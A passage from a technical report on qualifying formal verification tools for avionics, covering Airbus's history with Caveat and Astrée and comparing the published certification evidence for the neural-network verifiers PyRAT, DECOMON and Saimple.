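Caveat's proofs still depended on conditions that Airbus had to ensure by other means. CEA researcher Correnson lists some of them in *From 80% to 99%* (2017). Developers had to follow coding rules and limit the use of different names for the same memory location. The proofs also assumed that the program had no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero. Airbus also analysed the compiled code, since Caveat works on source code.

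Astrée, sold by the German software company AbsInt, checks for the run-time errors that Caveat assumed were absent. Like PyRAT and Saimple, it is based on abstract interpretation. In 2003, Astrée proved in 80 minutes that 132,000 lines of flight-control code for an Airbus model contained no run-time errors. Its task is even easier to specify than Caveat's, because the rules of the C language already define most of these errors. Users don't have to write a requirement for each function, although they may have to state the ranges of the program's inputs. According to AbsInt, DO-178C lists run-time errors among the things to check in source code.

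Airbus's use of Astrée is a weaker precedent for qualification, however. Souyris and colleagues name Caveat, aiT and StackAnalyzer as qualified, but describe the use of Astrée as still under validation. About a decade later, in 2018, Brahmi and colleagues wrote that Airbus used Astrée "prior to certification", in contrast to the tools whose results earned certification credit. Like Astrée, aiT and StackAnalyzer are based on abstract interpretation, which they use to compute limits on running time and memory use. Tools based on the theory behind PyRAT and Saimple have therefore already been qualified, though for very different programs.

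Other companies may have gone further with Astrée. AbsInt's *Qualification Support Kits for Astrée* reports that leading corporations, especially in avionics, have used the kits for qualification under DO-178B, but it doesn't name the corporations. A kit contains Astrée's operational requirements, test cases, a table linking the two, and software that runs the tests automatically. It also includes documents on how AbsInt develops the tool, including plans for configuration management and quality assurance. Customers can add tests for their own environments.

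Airbus's later tools also set a precedent for analysing rounding errors separately. Engineers can treat floating-point numbers as real numbers when proving properties of C functions if another analyser, FLUCTUAT, has proved that the rounding errors are small enough.

### What the three developers have published

The table compares what is public about each verifier with the kinds of evidence that qualification requires. "Not public" means that the item is part of source code the developer has not released. "Not mentioned" means that the item doesn't appear in the developer's main public account of the tool, which is the technical paper for PyRAT, Airbus's documentation for DECOMON and Numalis's product pages for Saimple. It could still exist elsewhere, for example in documents that customers receive.

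| Item | PyRAT | DECOMON | Saimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written soundness argument | published, for real-number arithmetic on a CPU | published in part: explains the methods but not rounding | not mentioned |
| Statement of limits | published | published in part | published in part, in the MLEAP report |
| Tests of the tool's code | not public | published | not public |
| Version history | not mentioned | published up to version 0.2.1 | not mentioned |
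| User documentation | published in part: technical paper | published | published in part: product pages and brochure |
| Independent results | published: VNN-COMP, Tsao and Talbot | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Announced qualification or kit | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |

PyRAT has the strongest evidence that its method is sound. Lemesle and colleagues explain why each abstract domain contains every possible output, which arithmetic the soundness claim covers and when the tool is complete. They also state limits, such as that hybrid zonotopes can handle only small networks. An applicant could base much of the DO-333 justification on their paper. PyRAT's competition results add some evidence about the code, although the organisers' tests don't correspond to any project's operational requirements.

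DECOMON has better evidence about its code than about its soundness. Outsiders can run its tests, and the release notes reproduced on Ecosyste.ms can help with the analysis of known problems by showing which faults remain in older versions. But the tests reflect the developers' priorities, so the applicant would still have to link them to written requirements and add tests for any requirements not covered.

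Saimple has the least public evidence about the tool itself. The validation documents that Numalis offers are about the customer's network. Numalis helped write the MLEAP report, so the table doesn't list the report's experiments as independent results. Some of the missing items may be available to paying customers, which would be normal for a commercial tool, and a buyer could make their delivery a condition of the contract.

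### How far "built for certification" is justified

The phrase "built for certification" fairly describes the developers' aims, since CEA, Airbus and Numalis all present their tools as a help in validating or certifying networks. But it overstates the published evidence. None of the three accounts includes a set of operational requirements with matching tests, which is the core of AbsInt's kit, so a buyer seeking to qualify one of these tools would still have most of the work to do.

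The developers can still make a good case. The tools' mathematics is well established, and a specialist can check most of it for PyRAT and DECOMON. PyRAT has been used on industrial problems from Technip Energies, Renault and Airbus, and Airbus has tried DECOMON on its own networks for aircraft parts. Numalis's chief executive edits the ISO/IEC 24029 series, and CEA researchers worked with Airbus on a certification approach based on the draft of ED-324/ARP6983.

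CEA and Airbus also know from their experience with Caveat how long it takes to turn a research tool into an accepted one. When Caveat became obsolete, they spent about seven years preparing its replacement, a part of CEA's Frama-C platform. In 2012, the new tool automatically proved between 35% and 100% of the required statements, depending on the program module. By 2016, it proved at least 90% in every module. PyRAT is now about seven years old and addresses a less settled problem, so it is not surprising that no qualification has been announced.

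Much of this is arguably research code from small teams. In late 2024, Lemesle and colleagues listed five main contributors to PyRAT, two of them as past contributors, and DECOMON's team is also small. Aircraft programmes can last for decades, and if a key developer leaves during one, the manufacturer may have to maintain the tool itself. It could do so with DECOMON because it has the source code, but for PyRAT or Saimple it would need an agreement with the developer.

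PyRAT depends on NumPy and PyTorch, and DECOMON on Keras and its backend, all of which contain far more code than the verifiers. According to Pothon, DO-330 requires a review of a tool's interfaces with external components only at TQL-1 and TQL-2. At TQL-5, an applicant can test the verifier and its libraries together as one installation. This makes qualification easier, but a library bug is just as dangerous, and the applicant must assess the installation again after each library update.

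Qualification applies to a tool's use on a particular system, so the complaint that no authority has approved any of the tools needs similar care. A fairer criticism is that none of the developers' accounts describes a project that has completed qualification.

An applicant could also avoid qualifying the verifier by qualifying a separate program that checks its proofs. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) investigated this approach for NASA in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*. The formal tool records its proof in a certificate, which the separate program then checks.

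The methods in PyRAT and DECOMON seem well suited to checking by a separate program. In PyRAT's constrained zonotopes, any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound, and in DECOMON, any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line for a ReLU. If the tools saved the values they found, a checker could recompute the bounds without repeating the search for good values. It could use exact fractions to avoid rounding error. The checker should not use PyTorch or Keras, because a fault in a shared library could affect both programs. For a branch-and-bound proof, it would also have to confirm that the parts cover the whole input region, and with thousands of parts the certificate could become very large.

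### Rules for tools that verify neural networks

EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* recognises both DO-330 and the European edition of DO-333. But DO-330 doesn't define when a tool needs qualification or at what level. According to Pothon, the standard for each field has to declare DO-330 applicable and define those criteria. DO-178C does this for conventional airborne software, including the code that runs a neural network.

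Some checks apply only to machine learning, such as whether a trained model is stable across its operational design domain. ED-324/ARP6983 is still a draft, and its final version would need either its own criteria for these checks or a reference to the criteria in DO-178C.

PyRAT, DECOMON and Saimple are conventional programs that analyse AI. EASA's September 2026 paper, which ties the level of qualification to risk, covers tools that contain AI, but DO-178C applies much the same principle to conventional tools. An applicant who wants to use one of the three verifiers before the new standard is final could agree the level and the evidence with the authority in advance, as Airbus did with Caveat.
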